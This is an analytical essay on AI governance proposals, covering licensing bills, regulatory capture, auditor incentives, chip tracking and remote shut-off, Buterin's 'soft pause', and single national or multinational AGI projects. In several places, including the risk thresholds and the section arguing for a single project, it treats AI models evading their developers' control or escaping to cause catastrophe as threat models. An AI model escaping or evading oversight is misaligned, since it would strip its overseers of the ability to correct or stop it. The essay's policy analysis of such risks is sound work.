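Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes how Anthropic has circulated its own bill. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would test the models and report any such risk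 within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The bill would override some state AI laws.

A threshold like this makes abuse harder, because an official who dislikes a company can't block its model over a vague concern. But it also makes real dangers harder to stop, because tests for dangerous abilities are still imperfect, and officials may suspect that a model could evade control long before they can show that the risk is imminent. In the inequality for judging oversight, the threshold lowers both q, the chance of abuse, and d, the share of dangerous failures that the enforcer prevents.

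Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Under his plan, the government could block risky training as well as release, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The plan is an outline for legislation, and Congress has not enacted it.

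Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers. Brokers must join FINRA, and their fees provide most of its funding. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves its rules. A broker whom FINRA punishes can appeal within the organisation, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. A similar body for AI could pay engineers far more than a government department can, and its members could appeal bad decisions at several levels. But it would depend on the companies for both money and information, so its supporters would have to trust the agency above it to notice if it treated them leniently.

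### What a licensing regime takes on trust

Licensing works only if the regulator can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, stays independent of the companies it licenses and doesn't use its power for other purposes.

Regulators would find it difficult to judge models competently because the developers have most of the knowledge. Companies run most drug trials, and the FDA checks the results against rules it has developed over decades. AI has no equally settled tests, and developers change their models much more often than drug companies change their drugs. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to independent testing, but even government evaluators inside a company would need its staff to explain the systems and tell them which versions exist. The other two bills put outside organisations between the company and the state, and those organisations would need the same cooperation.

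Choosing the Commerce Department also makes independence harder. Part of the department's job is to promote American business, so it has a reason to approve AI that American companies could sell abroad. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Largely for that reason, Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave regulation to a separate agency.

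The third worry is that officials will misuse the power. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary, and could want to delay a model because its maker had criticised him. Opponents of licensing can point to 2026, when the government used an export-control order against Anthropic's models and senators complained that its standards for judging new models under Executive Order 14409 were opaque (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). But that record also supports a statute. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If officials are going to press companies about their releases anyway, published standards and a right of appeal would leave them less room for favouritism.

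### How a regulator comes to serve the companies

Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates, can happen even when every official is honest. A licensing office needs engineers who understand frontier models, and most of those engineers work for a few companies or hope to. The office also gets most of its information from the companies' staff, whom it may meet every week. An official who refuses a licence will hear from the company's lawyers and perhaps from its allies in Congress, while the people a bad model would hurt don't yet know that it would hurt them. After some years, the office may see risks much as the companies do.

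Capture can also make rules stricter. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Suppose the testing and paperwork for a licence cost $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, and half for one that takes in $40 million. The large company might sincerely support the rule as a safety measure and still gain from it.

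Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture for a RAND study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen of them mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers work on, and 13 mentioned advocacy such as lobbying. Ten mentioned the industry's influence over academic research, and nine its management of information. The study shows how capture might happen but not how often it does, because it reports the beliefs of a small group of experts and doesn't trace particular laws to particular companies.

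The evidence from aviation is much more detailed. The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees carry out many safety checks on its behalf, because it doesn't have enough engineers to do them all. Boeing employees in this role helped certify the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on flights in October 2018 and March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

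The Democratic staff of the House transportation committee investigated for 18 months, using company and agency records and interviews. In September 2020, they reported that Boeing had withheld important information about its MCAS software from the FAA and airlines. Boeing didn't tell the FAA that in a 2012 simulator test, one of its pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the responding Boeing employees who did checks for the FAA reported possible undue pressure. These employees were supposed to act for the regulator, but Boeing paid them and controlled their careers.

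Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, yet the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Delegation doesn't always end badly, either. American passenger airlines had no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, and the FAA delegated checks throughout. But aviation regulators can rely on accident investigators and decades of experience with earlier designs to catch what a certifier misses. AI regulators would start with much less of either, and might not get a second chance after a catastrophic first failure.

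### The reviewer who refused thalidomide

The best-known success of approval before release came in 1960, when the drug company William S. Merrell asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe were already prescribing. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had just joined the agency. The law then let a company sell a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected, so Kelsey had to keep finding the application incomplete. Merrell pressed her repeatedly and complained to her superiors, but she kept asking for better evidence of safety.

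Early in 1961 she read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* from a doctor whose patients had developed nerve damage while taking the drug, and she asked Merrell whether thalidomide might also harm a fetus. By the end of that year doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. The drug injured more than 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States had 17 known cases, some caused by samples Merrell had given doctors for trials.

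Kelsey succeeded without a laboratory of her own to test the drug, because she could demand evidence from the company, had a source of information it didn't control, and worked for superiors who backed her. Canada also reviewed new drugs, but it let thalidomide onto the market in 1961. Having an approval process therefore wasn't enough, and a better-designed one would have depended less on Kelsey. In 1962 Congress changed the default so that a new drug needed the FDA's positive approval, and it required companies to prove that their drugs worked.

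The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year, and he found little evidence that the remaining drugs were better. Other researchers have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. Patients who die for lack of a drug that nobody developed are much harder to count than the victims of a bad one. A strict AI regulator's mistakes would be hard to see for the same reason.

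### Two objections from distrust of government

Tabarrok's *AI Regulation is Unsafe* makes the public-choice case against putting governments in charge. He divides AI's dangers into misuse by people and misalignment, in which AI systems act against human interests. He expects some rules on misuse to be sensible, but many to be costly and to protect small, well-organised groups, because officials get more blame for harms they allow than for benefits they prevent. He expects governments to neglect the risk of misalignment and to push AI forward for their own purposes, including military ones. He concludes that government involvement would limit the benefits of AI and make its most dangerous parts worse.

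Fear of blame makes officials too strict about drugs, but it may not make them strict about catastrophic AI risks. A drug regulator expects to still be in office when a bad drug's victims appear on television. An AI regulator who approves a slightly riskier model each year may never see the harm, but will hear constantly from companies and from colleagues worried about China. Tabarrok's two predictions are therefore compatible, because a regulator could be too strict with ordinary products and too lenient with the most dangerous ones.

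His argument about misalignment has weakened since 2024, when he wrote that no government was seriously considering rules against misalignment. The SAFE AI Act would address that danger by letting officials restrict automated AI research and require human oversight of it. But the act is still a draft, and his point about military uses remains strong because a law for companies does little to restrain a government's own projects.

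In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed the company for state laws that hurt start-ups. Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" that Sacks also called Amodei's November 2026 plan regulatory capture.

Amodei answered the 2025 charge by noting that SB 53, the California safety law that Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so it had no reason to hurt them. The exemption is a good reply to the claim that the law keeps small rivals out, but it doesn't rule out that Anthropic is seeking lighter rules for itself. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws and set a high bar for blocking a model, and both provisions would benefit a large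 developer.

Behavioural symmetry also applies to Sacks, a venture capitalist, because investors in start-ups gain or lose from AI rules too. Neither man's interests show whether a law would work. A test that catches dangerous models is useful even if a company proposed it for selfish reasons, though lawmakers should look hard at the thresholds and exemptions the company chose.

### Regulating companies and certifying auditors

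Some critics of licensing would regulate the large developer as a whole instead of each model. Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). A law that covers every model above some amount of training compute can miss a dangerous model that took less, and can burden a small company that poses little risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest instead covering companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research, such as $1 billion a year. Regulators could then examine how a company guards its model weights and uses its systems internally, as bank supervisors examine a whole bank instead of approving each loan.

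The July version of the FRONTIER Act mixed the two approaches. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. One with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual independent audit. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office said in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that tying the rules to spending would spare smaller innovators unnecessary red tape.

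Regulating companies requires less trust in an official's judgement of any one model than approving each model does, and it gives the government fewer chances to delay a product for political reasons. But it requires more trust in the company between inspections, because a developer with excellent procedures can still release a dangerous model without outside approval.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Ball proposed that the government authorise and oversee private organisations that certify developers. Certification would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Several certifiers could try different standards, and no single official could stop a model. But developers would have less fear of lawsuits, so the certifiers' standards would have to be strict enough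 to make up for it.

The United States has tried something similar in finance. The SEC recognised a few private credit-rating agencies, and banks that issued mortgage securities paid them for ratings. The agencies were therefore judging their own customers, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Moody's, one of the agencies, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report.

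Anthropic's draft bill partly guards against this by barring developers from tying their evaluators' pay to the results. An evaluator might still be lenient with a developer to win next year's contract. In the Gujarat pollution experiment, the researchers went further by assigning auditors to plants at random, paying them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecking some of their readings.

To see why assignment matters, suppose an AI auditor earns $5 million a year from one developer and expects a 60% chance of losing that client if it writes a damning report. Reporting honestly would then cost it $3 million on average. If being caught in a false report would cost it a government certificate worth $30 million, officials would have to catch more than one false report in ten to make honesty more profitable. If officials assigned the auditors, a damning report wouldn't lose the auditor any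 business, and officials could check much less often. Yet in December 2026, according to Hashim and colleagues, a White House group called the SI Force was telling frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. If the developers choose their own auditors, the arrangement will resemble the one in Gujarat before the experiment.

Relying on certified auditors would therefore shift only some of the trust from government to auditors. Officials would still decide who could be an auditor and when to withdraw a certificate, and those powers are also open to capture and political abuse. The government could employ fewer experts than a licensing office needs, because they would repeat only a sample of the tests. But those experts would have to be good enough to find what an auditor had missed, and the developer would have to give them the same access to its models as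 the auditor had.

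## Monitoring the chips that AI runs on

Licensing officials and auditors depend on developers to tell them which models they have trained and how. A developer could leave a training run out of its report, but it would have trouble hiding the tens of thousands of chips it used. Those chips fill large buildings, draw as much electricity as a town and come from very few suppliers. Supporters of compute monitoring therefore want governments to watch the chips.

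Compute has three properties that make it easier to govern than data or algorithms, as Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Large training runs are detectable because they need physical infrastructure. Governments can deny people compute by blocking chip sales, but they can't block access to an idea this way. Compute is also measurable, and the number of operations in a training run is a rough guide to what the model can do. In 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel made the most advanced logic chips, with TSMC far ahead, and all three depended on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest patterns.

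*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this bottleneck to build a "Compute Pause Button". Registries and customer checks would show where the chips are and who uses them, limits built into the hardware would cap what the chips can do, and export and production controls would determine who gets them. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare these three parts to the legs of a tripod, because the system would fail if one were missing.

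Even a simple count of a developer's chips lets an inspector calculate the most computing they could have done. For example, 50,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second can do at most about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. The inspector can therefore be sure that the developer didn't use them to train a model requiring 10²⁷ operations in that time, even if the developer lies. But if the developer reports one training run of 10²⁵ operations, that accounts for less than 3% of the chips' capacity, and the count doesn't show whether the rest served customers or went into a second, secret run.

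### Five ways to watch or limit a chip

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a scale from usable now to speculative. The five that matter most for trust are at very different stages:

| Mechanism | What works now | What still needs work |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Searching trade data for suspicious shipments | A register of individual chips, which needs engineering but no basic research |
| Customer checks by cloud companies | Usage records, and suspending customers' accounts | Identity checks that work across several companies |
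| Location verification | Software that estimates where a chip is, now in early use | Versions that resist serious tampering |
| On-chip metering | Counters that engineers use to find faults | Meters that a chip's owner can't alter |
| Remote limits or shut-off | Cutting off a cloud customer | Secure switches inside the chips, and governments willing to accept them |

A registry would give every advanced chip a serial number and record each sale until the chip was destroyed, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium. Recording chips as they leave the factory would be fairly easy because few factories make them. Keeping the registry accurate would be harder because owners can sell chips without reporting it. Inspectors would have to visit data centres and check serial numbers against the registry, which they could do today, but only at a limited number of sites.

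Cloud companies could check their customers' identities as banks do. They already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long. Software trained on such records has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, according to Ansari, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. A customer can also split a job between companies. Training BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, took about 5.8 × 10²³ operations. In theory, somebody could divide that into 58 jobs of 10²² operations, the largest size that could go unreported under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty.

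Location verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. A server in Singapore could not get a reply from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, in less than 17 milliseconds, so a reply in 2 milliseconds would prove that the chip was much nearer. A slow reply proves little, because networks are often slow. Ansari cites an estimate by Brass and Aarne that several dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

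At best, the method can locate a chip to within about 20 miles, according to a Georgetown University estimate in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). It doesn't show who is using the chip, so a chip in Malaysia rented to a Chinese company would pass the test. In November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to address this by requiring licences for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. A smuggler could also pass the test by copying a chip's secret key onto a machine in Singapore.

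An on-chip meter would count operations and could stop the chip at a set total. In one design, 10,000 security blocks of about 40,000 transistors each would take up only 0.5% of the transistors on Nvidia's H100. The H100 already has counters, but people can access them through its firmware, the chip's built-in software. Ansari cites an estimate that secure meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely. If chip makers started in January 2027, secure meters would be widespread by mid-2032 at the earliest. A cap on training would also miss some dangerous improvements, because developers can improve a finished model by fine-tuning it with a small fraction of the original compute or by letting it reason for longer when it answers.

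Remote limits go further by letting somebody stop a chip after its sale. One proposal, offline licensing, would slow a chip to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expired. Intel already sells processors with features that customers pay to unlock, so the basic idea works commercially. But an AI chip would need a much stronger lock, because a government might want to break it.

Ansari therefore grades the security of these devices by who attacks them. Existing protections could in principle stop a company that tampers with the chip's software. A well-funded criminal group might steal keys by measuring the chip's power use, and a state laboratory could take a chip apart and alter its circuits. Doing that to thousands of chips would be impractical, so a state would do better to plant a flaw in a whole production run during design or manufacture. Ansari thinks the realistic goal is a chip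 that shows signs of tampering when inspectors examine it, rather than one nobody can break.

### Where the trust goes

Compute monitoring requires less trust in what developers say about their models, but more trust in the companies that make and house the chips. Google trains frontier models, designs its own AI chips and runs one of the largest clouds. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon has one in Anthropic. If these companies measured compute use, they would be checking themselves or businesses they partly own. Proponents who distrust developers because they profit from racing need a reason to expect the developers' cloud providers and shareholders to be stricter.

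Nvidia, the largest AI chip maker, also profits when its customers buy more. In March 2026 the American chip industry's trade group, which includes Nvidia, told Congress that mandatory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia's representatives had privately told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster, an Illinois Democrat who once designed chips as a physicist, said they never put this in writing. His account is second-hand, though Nvidia's later decision to require some customers to use a tracking tool is consistent with it.

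Nvidia is strengthening its own controls, but its new chief compliance officer will report to the chief executive, Jensen Huang, and to the board. The company first planned for the officer to report to a board committee, as Bonifacic (2026) notes in *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*. An officer whose job is to block profitable sales would be more independent under the original plan.

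Customer checks also give a chip maker commercially useful information. According to a report in The Information, summarised in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia requires cloud companies that rent out its chips to hand over their customer lists before allocating them any. The lists may help Nvidia catch smugglers. Nvidia also learns from them who wants its chips, at a time when its allocations decide which cloud companies grow.

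Countries that import chips would also have to trust the United States, which controls the supply chain, to use monitoring only for safety. The United States can restrict chips that American companies design, and it has persuaded allies to restrict some chipmaking machines. Ansari expects many importing countries to refuse remote shut-off because it requires this trust, however well the technology works. Their main alternative is to make their own chips, and the experts Ansari cites disagree about how close China is to doing that. If fear of monitoring led China to make its own chips sooner, the system would no longer cover the developers it was most intended to monitor.

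Whoever holds the keys has the most direct power. Even if a chip stops by itself when it has no licence, somebody has to decide which chips get one. This makes it different from the tyre spikes in Hurwicz's car park, which treat every car alike and need no honest guard.

A tool for checking a treaty can also serve surveillance or coercion. Treaty inspectors want to know where the chips are, who uses them and roughly what they are doing. Spies want the same information about a rival's laboratories, and repressive governments want it about their critics. A chip that needs a licence to run checks only whether the licence is valid, so it stops whether an official withheld the licence over a banned training run, a trade dispute or a personal grudge. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect a nuclear plant with the host state's consent but can't turn it off remotely.

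The harm from abuse (A in the inequality for judging oversight) is much greater for remote shut-off than for registries. A corrupt official with access to a registry can leak secrets or harass people, while one with a shut-off key can disable a country's data centres. Supporters of shut-off therefore need much better evidence that officials can be trusted than supporters of registries do.

### The Clipper chip and Nvidia's refusal of kill switches

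In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a similar bargain for telephones. Its Clipper chip would encrypt calls, but the government would keep a copy of every chip's key. To make abuse harder, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and an office in the Treasury would each hold half of each key. Police with legal authority to wiretap could obtain both halves. Civil-liberties groups and much of the computer industry objected, and foreign customers had little reason to buy phones that the US government could tap. The two agencies were also less independent than they looked, because both answered to the president.

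The chip didn't reliably give the police access either. It sent a data field with each call so that the police could recover the call's key, and a 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from faking the field. Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that a user could try random fields until the chip accepted one, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would still be encrypted, but the police couldn't use the fake field to recover its key. Few people outside government bought the chip, and by 1996 the administration had effectively abandoned it.

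The Clipper precedent applies more to shut-off keys than to location checks, which reveal far less than a phone tap. But buyers may not trust the keyholder to limit itself to checking location. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips but published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20.

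Within a week, Nvidia denied in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), that its chips had kill switches or backdoors. It argued that they never should, because hackers and hostile states would find and exploit them, and it cited Clipper as a precedent. Nvidia wanted to keep its Chinese customers, but its argument about hackers doesn't depend on its motives, and Blaze's discovery supports the argument. The argument is strongest against secret or centrally controlled switches, and weaker against a location check that the owner knows about and outsiders can examine.

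China's suspicions about what might come next had some basis. Foster had already told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from booting up. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. A Chinese buyer could reasonably see tracking as the first step towards shutting chips off, even if most supporters of tracking don't want that.

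### The Chip Security Act and smuggling

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop American AI chips from reaching China illegally. It would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. It was still not law on 4 December 2026, but the day before, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the plan needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. But in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group for AI security, gave at least a couple of the chip measures no more than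 a 65% chance of passing.

The drafted act lets the department use inspections, statements from companies or location pings, and the choice affects what it has to trust. Pings need trustworthy chips and servers, and inspections need honest inspectors. If the department accepts only statements, it will be taking the companies' word, which monitoring was supposed to make unnecessary.

The act also covers only chips that leave the United States, so it would not reveal what American frontier developers were training at home. It guards against foreign buyers but not against American companies or the American government. This makes sense as export control, but a safety proposal based on distrust of every developer would also have to track chips inside the United States.

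On 30 November, without waiting for Congress to act, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which lets American officials audit where chips are. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, but Nvidia has set no date for the requirement. The software relies on signed reports, which work only on Nvidia's newer chips, and a well-resourced opponent could fake a chip's location (Voltgrid News). The requirement will also burden honest customers. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), an American reseller with a Malaysian branch said that clients who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance.

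Export controls on chips have been in force since 2022, and smuggling is the best evidence of how well governments enforce them. Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's advanced chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of chips.

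The first estimate's range is very wide, but even its low end matters for a treaty. Somebody who gathered 10,000 smuggled chips in one place, each as fast as an H100, could reach the draft treaty's 10²⁴ limit in a little over a day. Chip controls still make large projects slower and more expensive, since smugglers charge for the risk and can't easily supply a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips. The controls are therefore better at slowing a big competitor than at guaranteeing that nobody has a hidden cluster.

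Smuggling also raises the question of whether governments can rely on chip makers to report problems. The Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026) describes a June 2026 letter in which Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the accuracy of Nvidia's public statements about the diversion of chips to China. Her letter cites a Bloomberg headline reporting that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had denied any diversion. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China. He may have learned more by then, but regulators who had relied on his earlier denial would have overlooked the smuggling.

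### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a shut-off that no single government could control. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025) he says he would try legal liability for AI's harms first. If that proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical time. He calls this a "soft pause", since some computing would continue and ordinary laptops would be exempt.

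Each industrial-scale AI chip would contain a trusted component that let it run only if it received signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip in the world, so if any one body refused to sign, every chip would stop. Nobody could therefore shut down a critic's data centre or a rival country's laboratories while keeping their own running.

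This is a good answer to the worry about selective coercion, though some countries would lose far more than others from a general halt. A country that had few AI chips, or that made its own without the component, could press one of the bodies to refuse and lose little itself. The technology is also a long way off. Ansari rates the related idea of several parties jointly authorising training runs as speculative, with no prototype and no agreement on what should happen if one party doesn't respond.

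The number of signatures required determines which of two failures is more likely. Chips may keep running when they should stop (a wrongful permission), or stop when they should run (a wrongful halt). Suppose each of three signers independently has a 0.1 chance of being captured, meaning that it does what an outsider wants instead of its job.

If all three must sign, a wrongful permission requires capturing all of them, which has a probability of 0.1³, or 0.001. A wrongful halt requires capturing at least one, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9³, or 0.271. If two signatures are enough, either failure requires capturing at least two signers, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 0.028.

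Buterin's rule of three out of three therefore suits people who think a wrongful permission would be catastrophic and far more harmful than a wrongful halt. On these numbers, moving from two signatures to three lowers the chance of a wrongful permission by 0.027 and raises the chance of a wrongful halt by 0.243, so the stricter rule is worthwhile only if a wrongful permission would be at least nine times as harmful. The weekly schedule makes halts more likely still. If each signer had a 1% chance of failing to sign in any week, through pressure or a computer fault, the chance of at least one accidental halt in a year would be about 79%.

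All of this assumes that the signers fail separately. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance of a single event, such as pressure from a powerful government, that captures all three at once. Each signer's total chance of capture is still 0.1, but the results change:

| Rule and failure | Independent signers | 5% chance of joint capture | Signers always captured together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three sign: wrongful permission | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
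| All three sign: wrongful halt | 0.271 | 0.192 | 0.100 |
| Two of three sign: wrongful permission | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.100 |
| Two of three sign: wrongful halt | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.100 |

Under Buterin's rule, a small chance that the signers are captured together makes a wrongful permission about 50 times as likely as if each were captured independently. If they always fail together, three signers are no safer than one. Wrongful halts become rarer, but only because captures that would have happened separately now coincide.

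Signers that are separate organisations can still share a weakness. Three international bodies might depend on the same few governments for money, or keep their signing keys in equipment from the same supplier. All three would also rely on the component that checks their signatures. If its designer left a flaw like the one Blaze found in Clipper, the owner of a data centre could keep its chips running without gaining control of any signer.

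## Building advanced AI in a single project

A single project would have only one organisation do the most advanced AI work, whereas licensing and chip monitoring let several companies build advanced AI under supervision. Most supporters of a single project are thinking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every cognitive task.

### The case for having only one

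A project without competitors would not face the pressure that makes companies afraid to pause alone. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor was overtaking it. A government project could set one threshold for stopping without worrying that another American developer would ignore it.

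Supporters also worry about theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and nobody can take the copy back. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to protect their weights from a determined state. A single project would have fewer systems to guard, and the government's best security experts could help guard them.

A single project would also mean fewer chances for something to go wrong. Suppose each project has an independent 5% chance of building a system that escapes control and causes a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 5% with one project, 14% with three, and 23% with five. It doesn't help much if most of the projects are careful, because a failure at any one of them would cause a catastrophe.

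Opponents reply that one success may be enough too. A company that found a reliable way to align AI could share it, or use its own systems to contain a competitor's. In the example, three projects are safer than one if the safe ones would contain an unsafe one more than 65% of the time. Supporters doubt that safe projects would succeed that often, because they think killing people is easier than protecting them and don't expect companies to give valuable research to competitors. Companies that train their models in similar ways would also tend to fail together, so extra projects would add both less danger and less protection than these numbers suggest.

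### Who would control it

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a national project in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would take charge of AGI, that the leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and that Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. He thought a start-up could not resist Chinese espionage alone, and that superintelligence needed a saner chain of command than a private company could provide.

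In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a national AI project its top recommendation. MeriTalk quotes its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This version of a single project would end the race between American companies so that the US could beat China to AGI. Its leaders would still have a reason to cut corners because they would still have a competitor.

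Neither plan has been carried out. By May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, most of Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on track, but the companies hadn't merged and Congress hadn't provided the trillions of dollars.

A multinational consortium would divide control among states. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed one in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). Their consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The plan therefore requires everything a global pause requires, plus members who can run a laboratory together without one of them taking the results for itself.

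Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has explored a single project controlled by a coalition of democracies. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that AGI improves itself so quickly that the first project to build it could disarm every army and become, in effect, a world government. Nobody designed company boards to hold that much power, and a single government might turn authoritarian. If several democracies shared control, the others could resist a member that turned authoritarian.

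Forethought suggests giving each member a fixed number of votes, so that no country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens, and weighting the votes so that small countries don't have far more say per person than large ones. It would exclude authoritarian states from governing the project but offer them major benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. It also wants the rules to be temporary, because people should be able to design better ones later with AI's help. Its precedent is Intelsat, the satellite consortium, which began under interim rules in 1964 and replaced them with permanent ones in 1973. But no member of Intelsat could have used satellites to conquer the others, whereas members of an AGI coalition might be unable to enforce the expiry date against whoever ran the data centres.

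| Version | Who controls it | What its supporters take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| National project | One government, and in practice its leader | The leader won't misuse it or rush to beat a foreign rival |
| Multinational consortium | The member states | Members won't cheat, and can agree on when to stop |
| Coalition of democracies | Democratic governments with weighted votes | Members stay democratic and give up power when the interim rules expire |

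### Government ownership in 2026

The American debate about public ownership in 2026 was more about money and democratic control than ending a race. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders published a bill that would make AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales hand half their stock to a public fund. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) says a seven-member board, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund. Sanders wants the fund to use its votes to stop harmful decisions. President Trump has also shown interest in government stakes, and Altman has offered the government about 5% of OpenAI, worth $42.6 billion, according to a Financial Times report described by Morin (2026).

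Others want outright nationalisation. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for the government to seize the companies. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, proposes turning the two companies into national laboratories overseen by Congress, but only if investors give up on them. Anthropic's share sale in November, which the Associated Press called the biggest ever, suggests investors haven't given up on that company.

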